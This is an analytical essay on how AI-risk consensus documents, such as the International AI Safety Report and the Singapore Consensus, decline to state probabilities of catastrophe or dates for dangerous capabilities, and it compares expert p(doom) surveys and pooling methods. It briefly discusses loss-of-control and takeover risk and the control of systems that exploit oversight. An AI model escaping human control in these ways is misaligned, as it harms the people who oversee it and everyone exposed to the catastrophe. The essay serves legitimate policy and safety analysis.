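# What scientific consensus documents on extreme AI risk decline to commit to

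## The documents, and what counts as declining to commit

Since 2023, groups of senior scientists have issued joint texts about extreme risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk of very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction. That year, heads of AI companies and leading researchers signed one of the first, a single sentence calling for work against extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much longer texts followed. They are consensus documents, a form familiar in other sciences, which many scientists issue jointly and which contain only what they can all accept.

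A legislator, regulator or company safety officer who consults one of these documents has to decide how likely a catastrophe is, how soon the dangerous abilities could arrive, whether some development should stop, whether anyone should be free to download the strongest models, and which companies are falling short. Whether a document contains answers, and how firm they are, depends partly on the task its contributors took on, and those tasks differ a good deal.

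### The four texts

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the shortest of the four main texts, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024 and describes itself as a "short consensus paper". Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They explain how future systems that pursue goals on their own could cause harm on a very large scale, and then recommend what companies and governments should do about it. They argue that regulators should require developers to report incidents and register key facts about their most advanced systems, and that outside auditors should get access from the start of development. Developers should carry the burden of proof by making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence,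 that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits. Governments should also prepare to license the most capable future systems and, in some circumstances, to halt them. Policy takes up about as much of the paper as technical research does, and no clause excludes policy from the paper's scope.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries met to set research priorities for AI safety. They came from universities, civil society, government safety institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A committee of eight (Bengio, Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang) had prepared a consultation draft, which went through several rounds of written and in-person comment. The final document sorts open research problems into three areas: assessing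 risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Its organisers sought points of "broad consensus", a looser standard than unanimity. They limited the discussion to technical safety research and left out research on AI policy.

A revised edition came out in July 2026, after a second meeting that May with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth heading, the resilience of society to failures and misuse, and a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. It still excludes policy research, and the contributors now state outright that they have not written a policy document. But it comes closer to policy than the earlier edition did. A new part maps the research priorities to policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, for funders and standard-setters. In the conclusion, the contributors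 say that technical solutions need to be accompanied by robust policies, and they ask policymakers to obtain better reporting from the leading developers.

The fourth text, the *International AI Safety Report*, has the most official standing. Governments initiated it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023, and the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, about 30 of them as writers under Bengio as chair, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and draws on evidence published before December 2025. It aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma: if they act too early, they may entrench measures that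 do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report does not tell them how to resolve this dilemma. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as it states at the start and again in the chapter on risk management.

Three of the four texts have a clause limiting what they say about policy. The two Singapore editions leave policy out entirely. Contributors there agreed on which problems researchers should study and did not consider questions such as the merits of a licensing law. In the International Report, Bengio and colleagues discuss laws, company policies and voluntary codes at length but do not recommend any. None of these clauses bars anyone from stating a fact or an estimate.

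The texts also differ in whose views they represent. The 25 authors in *Science* write for themselves, as "we". Contributors to the 2025 Singapore text took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The International Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Because it is a synthesis of research, "consensus document" is a slightly loose description, and a sentence in it is weaker evidence of what any one contributor thinks than a sentence in the *Science* paper.

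Even so, Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the researcher Sören Mindermann had a role in all four documents. This allows a rough comparison, because many of the leading people stay the same while the mandate changes.

Several terms recur in this literature. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which specified safety measures are required, while a red line is a capability or behaviour that a system must not have or show. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to take a named measure if it finds a named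 capability. A pause stops some AI development now, without waiting for a further finding, while a conditional halt takes effect only when a stated condition holds.

### What it takes to commit

A commitment here is a statement definite enough that a later reader could tell whether it was right or whether anyone followed it. The definition covers both facts and advice. For example, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the International Report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This is a factual commitment because readers can check it against measurements from the time.

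Advice often fails the test even when it sounds urgent. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues write that national AI institutions will need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any current plan would give them. The direction is clear, but the sentence gives no amount, so a government that doubled its institute's budget could not tell whether it had followed the advice.

The same paper also makes a clear commitment. Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Some of the money would go to research on making AI reliably safe, such as understanding the inner workings of models or overseeing systems that are good at exploiting weaknesses in oversight. The rest would go to research that helps people govern AI or limit the damage when safety fails, such as tests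 for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks. The call specifies who should spend the money, how much and on what, and 25 people put their names to it. Some of them had ties to the industry, either then or later. Jeff Clune was an adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan took a post there after the group had written the manuscript.

The call to spend one-third on safety and ethical use is imprecise in some ways. It sets no deadline, and the paper argues from the size of the stakes without showing how it arrived at the fraction. It describes one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", although a company that spent the rest on capabilities would be spending twice as much on them as on safety. "Safety and ethical use" is also a wide category, and an accountant might include all or none of the work on making a chatbot more reliable. The call is still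 definite enough to check, because if a company spent only a tenth of its budget on safety by any reasonable count, anyone with access to its books could show that it had fallen short. Agreement among many scientists therefore does not by itself rule out a number, and the claim that they could never have agreed on one needs evidence in each case.

The paper gives only limited evidence of how far budgets were from one-third. It reports that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, but a share of publications can't be compared directly with a share of spending. A company can pay for safety work and never publish it, and a cheap theoretical paper counts as much as one that used expensive computing power. Two years later, the revised Singapore edition put the growth in revenues from frontier models at over 400% in a year and reported that investment in capabilities continued to outpace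 safety efforts, but it didn't give the share of spending that went to safety.

### A scale with four steps

Most of the interesting passages fall between a firm commitment and nothing at all. Four steps are enough to sort them.

| Step | What the document offers on a question |
|---|---|
| Absent | No passage that addresses it |
| Described without a verdict | An account of the matter, or of what others do and think about it, but no position |
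| Conditional | A position that applies only if a stated condition holds |
| Committed | A position that applies as it stands and that a later reader could check |

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues write that regulators "should mandate whistleblower protections", which legally protect employees who report dangers at their own company. This commits to something definite because a country either has such a mandate or lacks one, though lawyers may argue over whether a weak statute counts.

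The International Report also includes whistleblower protections in a table of risk governance practices. There Bengio and colleagues explain that much AI development happens behind closed doors, so some governance frameworks include these protections to let people disclose potential risks to the authorities. Earlier in the same chapter, they list the protections among the measures that China, the European Union, the United States and others have called for or begun to put in place, and add that such measures may increase transparency and accountability. That remark leans towards approval, but Bengio and colleagues don't tell governments to adopt whistleblower protections or criticise those that lack them, so the measure counts as "described without a verdict".

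The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 does not address whistleblower protection, but it does discuss a related subject. It considers what happens when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its own system, and notes that the risk depends in part on whether internal processes exist to bring the problem to senior leadership. Whistleblower protection is for employees whose senior leadership has heard about the problem and done nothing. A reader could easily confuse the two and code the passage a step too high, so establishing that a subject is absent takes more than a word search.

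None of these three texts takes a conditional position on whistleblowers, but a hypothetical one might read, "If a developer's model crosses a stated capability threshold, the law should protect any employee who reports on it to a regulator." This would bind nobody until someone found the capability, and would then bind as firmly as the version in *Science*. How useful a conditional position is depends on how well it specifies both the condition and the requirement that follows. On another subject, Bengio and colleagues ask for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements if AI advances fast and looser ones if progress slows. Their proposal is clear about how a law should be structured but leaves open which milestones and requirements to use, so a legislator who adopted it would still have all the hard choices to make.

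The scale measures only how definite a statement is. A committed statement can be wrong, and a careful description can be more useful to a reader than a rash recommendation. A single document can fall on more than one step, because it may commit on one question and only describe another, or treat the same question both ways in different chapters.

### Why a document may be silent

A passage may come out low on the scale for at least three reasons: the question was out of scope, the contributors disagreed, or they agreed but didn't say so. If the question was out of scope, the passage's silence is no evidence about the answer. Disagreement is more informative, because it means that informed people have looked at the evidence and reached different conclusions. Unspoken agreement would be the most serious to miss, since the reader would then treat as open a question that the experts regard as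 more or less settled.

Scope is the easiest of the three to find in a text, because a clause usually states it. The *Singapore Consensus* leaves out whistleblower protections, and scope is enough to explain the omission, since whistleblower law is policy and the contributors had set policy research aside. Lack of an opinion is an unlikely reason, because six of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee in Singapore (Bengio, Maharaj, Russell, Song, Xue and Zhang) had signed the *Science* paper a year earlier, which demanded such protections.

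A scope clause explains only the omissions it covers. A rule against recommendations, for example, doesn't explain why a document leaves out an estimate. The clause also explains less if contributors sometimes ignore it. The 2026 Singapore edition puts policy research out of scope but closes with a request to policymakers for more transparency from developers, so the clause only partly explains why other policy questions go unmentioned. Organisers may exclude policy because they think neutrality will keep governments' trust, or because they expect contributors to disagree about it, in which case the clause itself reflects that expected disagreement.

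The documents sometimes describe disagreement in the field. On the labour market, Bengio and colleagues report in the International Report that some economists expect new jobs to offset job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The documents say much less about disagreement among their own contributors. The introduction to the International Report says that contributors "differ on some points" but doesn't list the points. The 2026 Singapore contributors are a little more specific, saying that not all of them agree on how to rank the research objectives. Readers can't tell from either remark whether a particular omission resulted from disagreement among the contributors.

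Unspoken agreement leaves the least evidence of the three, and a finished text can hardly prove it. The evidence has to come from what the same people have signed, written or said in surveys in their own names. Even a signature shows what a person could accept, but not what they would have written alone. Someone who signed the one-third call may privately have wanted half, or a tenth, and accepted a third as the figure that all 25 could agree on. The signatures also don't show what was believed by the hundred or so others who attended the Singapore meeting and never signed the *Science* paper.

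A point may also be missing for more mundane reasons that look the same in print. Perhaps nobody raised it, or somebody raised it late and it was cut to shorten the text. Drafts, reviewers' comments, minutes or a poll of the contributors could distinguish these cases from a real dispute. With only the published text, it is reasonable to presume that a question was out of scope where a scope clause plainly covers it, and that the contributors disagreed where they report disagreement on that very point. In the remaining cases the cause stays open, and a reader who guesses what the scientists "really think" is no longer relying on the document.

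## No probability of catastrophe

A legislator deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe will want to know how likely it is. The scope clauses allowed the contributors to give an estimate, but their passages on catastrophe and loss of control contain no probability. The wording used instead varies between documents, and some of it is more informative than the rest.

### What the texts offer instead

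In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues write that "we must take seriously the possibility" that highly powerful AI systems, able to outperform people across many critical domains, will arrive. On catastrophe, they write only that unchecked AI advancement "could culminate in" a large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. That wording fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two, so no later event could prove it wrong.

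Bengio and colleagues argue that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". That comparison also depends on how likely each mistake is, so they must be assuming that the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny, but they don't say how large they think it is.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is more open about the gap. It reports "a lack of expert consensus on the likelihood of loss of control" and quotes the first International Report, from January 2025, on expert opinion about the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. This claim about expert opinion can be checked, but it doesn't give the share of experts who held each view. It would be true whether 2% or 40% of experts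 thought loss of control likely.

The 2026 edition of the International Report describes two groups, one that finds loss-of-control scenarios implausible and one that finds them likely enough to merit attention given their severity. It no longer separately mentions the experts who expect loss of control, and it drops the phrase about the next several years. Bengio and colleagues don't explain these changes, which may reflect a shift in opinion or only a wish for a shorter sentence. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and they list "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. Their only firm judgement is that current AI systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require.

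The writers do accept expert forecasts as evidence about what AI will be able to do. In the foreword, Bengio presents more specific scenarios and forecasts as an improvement on the first edition, and the team worked on forecasts of AI capabilities with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. But the section on loss of control contains no such forecast of harm.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drops the sentence about missing consensus from its section on loss of control. It calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but adds that researchers can increasingly study it through the capabilities and tendencies of models. It also defines the goal of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of harm. In the 2025 edition,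 Tegmark and colleagues recommended suitable research methods, including probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use, and the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They did not apply these methods to their own participants.

### What contributors have said on their own account

Several of the same people have elsewhere given a "p(doom)", the field's term for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio speaking in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of 10–20% from Hinton, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety,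 and under 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Hendrycks contributed to both Singapore editions, so he and Bengio accepted the same text even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate of the risk as 50%, but he has offered two figures. His own impression is that the risk exceeds 50%, and he lowers this to 10–20% to account for the views of colleagues who worry less. So one person can honestly hold two probabilities, one from his own reasoning and one that treats other people's opinions as evidence, and a poll that doesn't specify which to report will get a mixture.

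Definitions vary as well. Amodei's range is for the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is much broader than extinction, and he includes failures of people, organisations and states as well as failures of the model. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that only some insiders mean literal extinction by "doom". Estimates also differ in their conditions and time limits. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

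Bengio himself has become warier of estimating the probability of catastrophe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that the likelihood of such events is very difficult to determine. They argue instead from the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid actions that might do grave harm even before the evidence is complete. That paper had 13 authors, all willing to argue openly for a different direction in AI research, and no government panel to satisfy. A large committee's need to remove controversial claims therefore does not fully explain why the International Report gives no number, since some of its leading contributors also avoid giving one when they write with like-minded colleagues.

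### What surveys and forecasting studies find

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. Random subsets of respondents received other versions of the question, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives medians of 5% or 10% for all three versions in its *FAQ*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

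Critics have questioned the sample because only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that those who don't worry about AI had never opened the invitation. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could identify, but it can't rule out a difference in private opinion between those who responded and those who didn't. In a more extreme case, the organisers of a public event at Harvard University put a very similar question to their audience and got a mean answer of 50.5%, which they thought was likely due in part to self-selection. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI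 safety, so some low estimates may come from people who have never studied the arguments. These two problems would bias the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows their relative size.

Newer studies define the event more tightly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The highest figure they list among the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from the 2023 survey, because the study counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as catastrophic. A bad enough computer failure could cause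 that loss without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Several people who helped write consensus documents that give no probability also signed a study that gives many. They include Malcolm Murray and Ben Bucknall, two of the chapter leads of the 2026 International Report, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text. Many who signed the study also served on its panel, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell who gave which number.

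The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey wave of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period. They answered for two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the first scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the second. Separate answers are useful because two experts who agree on the risk in each scenario may still differ on the overall risk if they expect different rates of progress. The median expert also gave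 a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

Hadshar and the same institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated existential risks for several months, with incentives for accurate and persuasive forecasts. By the end, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

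| Study | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm from dangerous capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
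| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Hadshar | Forecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

More discussion may not resolve the disagreement soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger looked together for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither changed its estimate much. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

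Close agreement would not prove much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a poll of 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of human experts. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are far from independent. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of human experts who read one another's papers.

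### From five opinions to one number

Suppose a committee has agreed on a definition of catastrophe and a time limit, and its five members put the probability at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The committee still has to choose how to combine these estimates.

The mean of the five probabilities is 13.2% and the median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the fifth root of their product. The result is odds of about 0.036, which convert back to a probability of about 3.5%. The highest of the three summaries is nearly four times the lowest, although all three use the same five probabilities.

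Each method makes sense under a different view of why the members disagree. If exactly one member has the correct model, and each is equally likely to have it, the mean is right because it weights each model by its chance of being true. If all five are reading the same evidence with some error, averaging the log-odds is more natural. On that scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a move from 1% to 10%. The median protects against a member who exaggerates.

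The methods are also sensitive to different members' estimates. Without the member at 50%, the mean falls from 13.2% to 4.0%. If the most optimistic member says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean hardly changes and the median doesn't change at all, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.5% to 1.4%. If a committee publishes only a pooled figure, readers can't see which method it chose, and a member who knew the method in advance could work out which way to exaggerate.

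Whether the missing probability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe, which has probability p and would cause a loss L. The expected benefit of the measure is p × r × L, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/(rL). If L is 100 and the measure halves the risk (r = 0.5), that threshold is C/50.

| Cost of measure | Threshold for p | Geometric mean of odds (3.5%) | Median (5%) | Mean (13.2%) |
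|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Act | Act | Act |
| 2 | 4% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| 3 | 6% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 7 | 14% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The method of pooling estimates affects the committee's decision only for measures that cost between about 1.7 and 6.6. The missing probability therefore matters little to a legislator considering, say, an inexpensive duty to report incidents, but a good deal when a measure is expensive enough to be worthwhile on some respectable estimates and wasteful on others.

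Someone might argue that extinction is bad enough to justify an enormous L, but that makes p nearly irrelevant only if r is not too small. With L at 10,000, a measure that costs 3 and halves the risk has a threshold of 0.06%, and even the most optimistic of the five members would approve it. If the same measure removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 30%, and p falls below it in all three summaries. Estimates of r are at least as hard to obtain as estimates of p. Tegmark and colleagues propose research on part of this problem that would try to quantify the chance that each promising method of controlling AI succeeds.

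The formula omits factors such as the measure's other benefits, any new risks it creates and any special aversion to irreversible loss. One can also start from the decision and work back to a threshold probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines the maximum probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. Scientists could publish such thresholds without agreeing on p, and a reader would then only need to judge whether her own estimate is above or below the threshold.

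### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest case against giving governments any probability of catastrophe. They start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, especially when the restriction is burdensome. A probability can supply such a reason only if it has a sound basis, and they consider three possible bases.

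The first is past frequency. A car insurer can price a policy because it has records of many similar drivers, but there is no record of AI causing human extinction, and it is unclear which past events are similar enough to count. Theory can sometimes replace frequency. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact partly from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave in society. That leaves subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability reached this way is mostly a feeling expressed as a number, which makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

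Defenders of forecasting reply that some forecasters have proven records. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of a long series of independent events that are actually almost impossible. If 1% were correct, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the first 299 happened. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her penalty would be only 0.0001 per forecast, so she could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still rank among the best. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who choose to study AI extinction were more worried about it beforehand. They conclude that governments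 should favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also finds selection effects and strong framing effects in expert surveys.

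However, a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. If it accepts the other figures in the example above but rejects the measure that costs 3, it acts as if p were below 6%. Stating a number would at least let others challenge it. The advice to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible also rules out any expensive measure whose only purpose is to prevent extinction, so in practice it treats an unknown probability as if it were close to zero.

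Bengio, Cohen and colleagues start from almost the same premise as Narayanan and Kapoor but give the opposite advice. They argue that because the likelihood of catastrophe is unknown and the severity extreme, developers should avoid experiments that might cause one. The dispute is mainly about who must make the case while probability estimates remain unreliable. Bengio and colleagues put that burden on those who would go ahead with development, not on those who would restrict it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Neither side can entirely avoid using probabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite the survey by Grace and colleagues as evidence that many researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and they need some such evidence because a precaution against every imaginable disaster would forbid nearly everything.

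Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2026 International Report, Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers, and Bengio was the chair. A group that includes one person who puts the risk at 10–20% and two who think no such figure should guide policy would have trouble agreeing on a number, or even on whether to look for one. They could all accept the phrase "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Disagreement is therefore a plausible reason that the report gives no probability, although no published minutes confirm it.

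Forecasters can also respond by asking about events near enough to check. The panel that gave 62% to a harmful event by 2050 also gave a one-in-four chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Forecasters can gain or lose credibility on questions like this. But such events are far removed from extinction, and the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration doubted that near-term answers would settle much.

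### Words in place of numbers

Climate scientists faced a similar problem and adopted a fixed vocabulary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns a probability range to each likelihood term: "virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. The IPCC uses a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees.

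Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the IPCC's rules for likelihood terms in a 2010 guidance note. The rules allow authors to base a likelihood term on statistics, models or the elicited views of experts, so the absence of past cases would not by itself rule out using one for AI. But they generally reserve the terms for findings that authors hold with high or very high confidence. Where confidence is lower, authors should report only the confidence, or describe the evidence and the level of agreement. An IPCC author who applied these rules to the evidence on loss of control would quite possibly write something close to what the International Report already contains.

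The scale would also be a poor fit for the decision in the worked example. Four of the five committee members' estimates, from 0.1% to 10%, fall within "very unlikely", and so do the thresholds of 2%, 4% and 6% that separate acting from not acting. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, but the scale would call that crash "very unlikely", which sounds like permission to ignore the risk.

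Readers often misunderstand such phrases even when they have the definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had meant. People consistently gave answers closer to 50% than the official ranges, and the answers varied with their politics and their existing views on climate change. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, with over 10,000 participants, and found the same tendency towards 50%. In every sample, participants who saw the numerical range beside the phrase came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better than those who could consult the IPCC's table of definitions.

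If the result carries over to AI, a reader who sees "could" or "uncertain likelihood" with no probability range has even less guidance than the participants who misread the IPCC. But the experiments measured understanding and don't show that anyone made better decisions as a result.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Richard Zeckhauser, comes closer to measuring how useful a numerical probability is. The researchers analysed 888,328 forecasts from a large tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts into a few bins that matched common verbal expressions, including those that American intelligence analysts use, and scored both versions against what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy, which suggests that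 their choice of, for example, 15% rather than 25% carried information.

Friedman and colleagues have shown that precision can be useful in a domain where many people expected it to be worthless, which counts against the view that numbers about complicated human affairs are always spurious. Their finding gives less support to a probability of extinction. The tournament asked about events that people could soon check, and its forecasters received regular feedback on their scores. Neither is available for a catastrophe that would happen once, so whether precision is also useful for AI catastrophe remains a guess.

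### Publishing the spread of views

A group that can't agree on a probability could still publish its members' individual estimates. It would first define the event, the period and the assumptions about progress and safeguards. It would then collect anonymous answers and publish all of them, along with the number of members who declined to give one. It could ask separately for each member's own impression and their view after hearing the others, which would avoid the confusion over Hinton's two figures.

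For a decision-maker, the spread can be more useful than a pooled figure. In the five-expert example, three experts give a probability above the 2% threshold for the measure that costs 1, and two give one above the 6% threshold for the measure that costs 3. A legislator who sees this knows that the case for the more expensive measure depends on a minority view, and she can ask those two experts what they know that the others don't. She can't learn this from the bare statement that opinion "varies greatly", which would be the same whether 90 of 100 contributors were above 2% or only 10 were.

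The spread would describe only the contributors' views. Organisers choose whom to invite, and a different list could shift the whole distribution, as the Harvard audience shows in an extreme form. Newspapers would probably print the mean or the highest answer. Officials and company employees might refuse to take part even anonymously, and those who did take part would know that their answers could influence policy towards their employers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly add that collecting a hundred unfounded estimates does not make them any better founded. There is some experimental evidence on the separate question of whether a wide spread would lower readers' trust in the rest of the document.

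The practical obstacles are smaller. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 people and published the data. The organisers in Singapore could have added a short questionnaire to any round of written comment.

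## No firm dates for dangerous capabilities

Even with a probability of catastrophe, a legislator would still need to know when dangerous abilities might arrive, because a law can take two years to pass and come into force. None of the four documents gives a date for loss of control or for the arrival of AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. They do discuss timing, however, and the latest is fairly specific about some harms.

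In *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues ask readers to take the possibility of highly powerful general systems seriously and add that these may arrive "within the current decade or the next", which means by the end of 2039. Because the sentence says only that they may arrive, it would be true whether someone built such a system in 2025 or nobody had built one by 2040. It rules out only the claim that no such system could appear before 2040.

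The range is wide enough that a minister who wanted an AI inspectorate ready by 2034 could cite it, and so could a colleague who wanted one by 2026. Bengio and colleagues come closer to setting a deadline when they note that climate change took decades to be acknowledged and confronted, and warn that for AI "decades could be too long".

### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 International Report looks ahead to a specific year, 2030. It describes four scenarios for that year, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up with Bengio and colleagues.

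| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer tasks, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Finish many digital tasks that might take a person a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
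| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report calls all four outcomes plausible and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. The descriptions are definite enough that a reader in 2030 could probably tell which outcome had happened. But the outcomes range from stagnation to human-level AI, so together they exclude very little, and nobody has assigned them probabilities.

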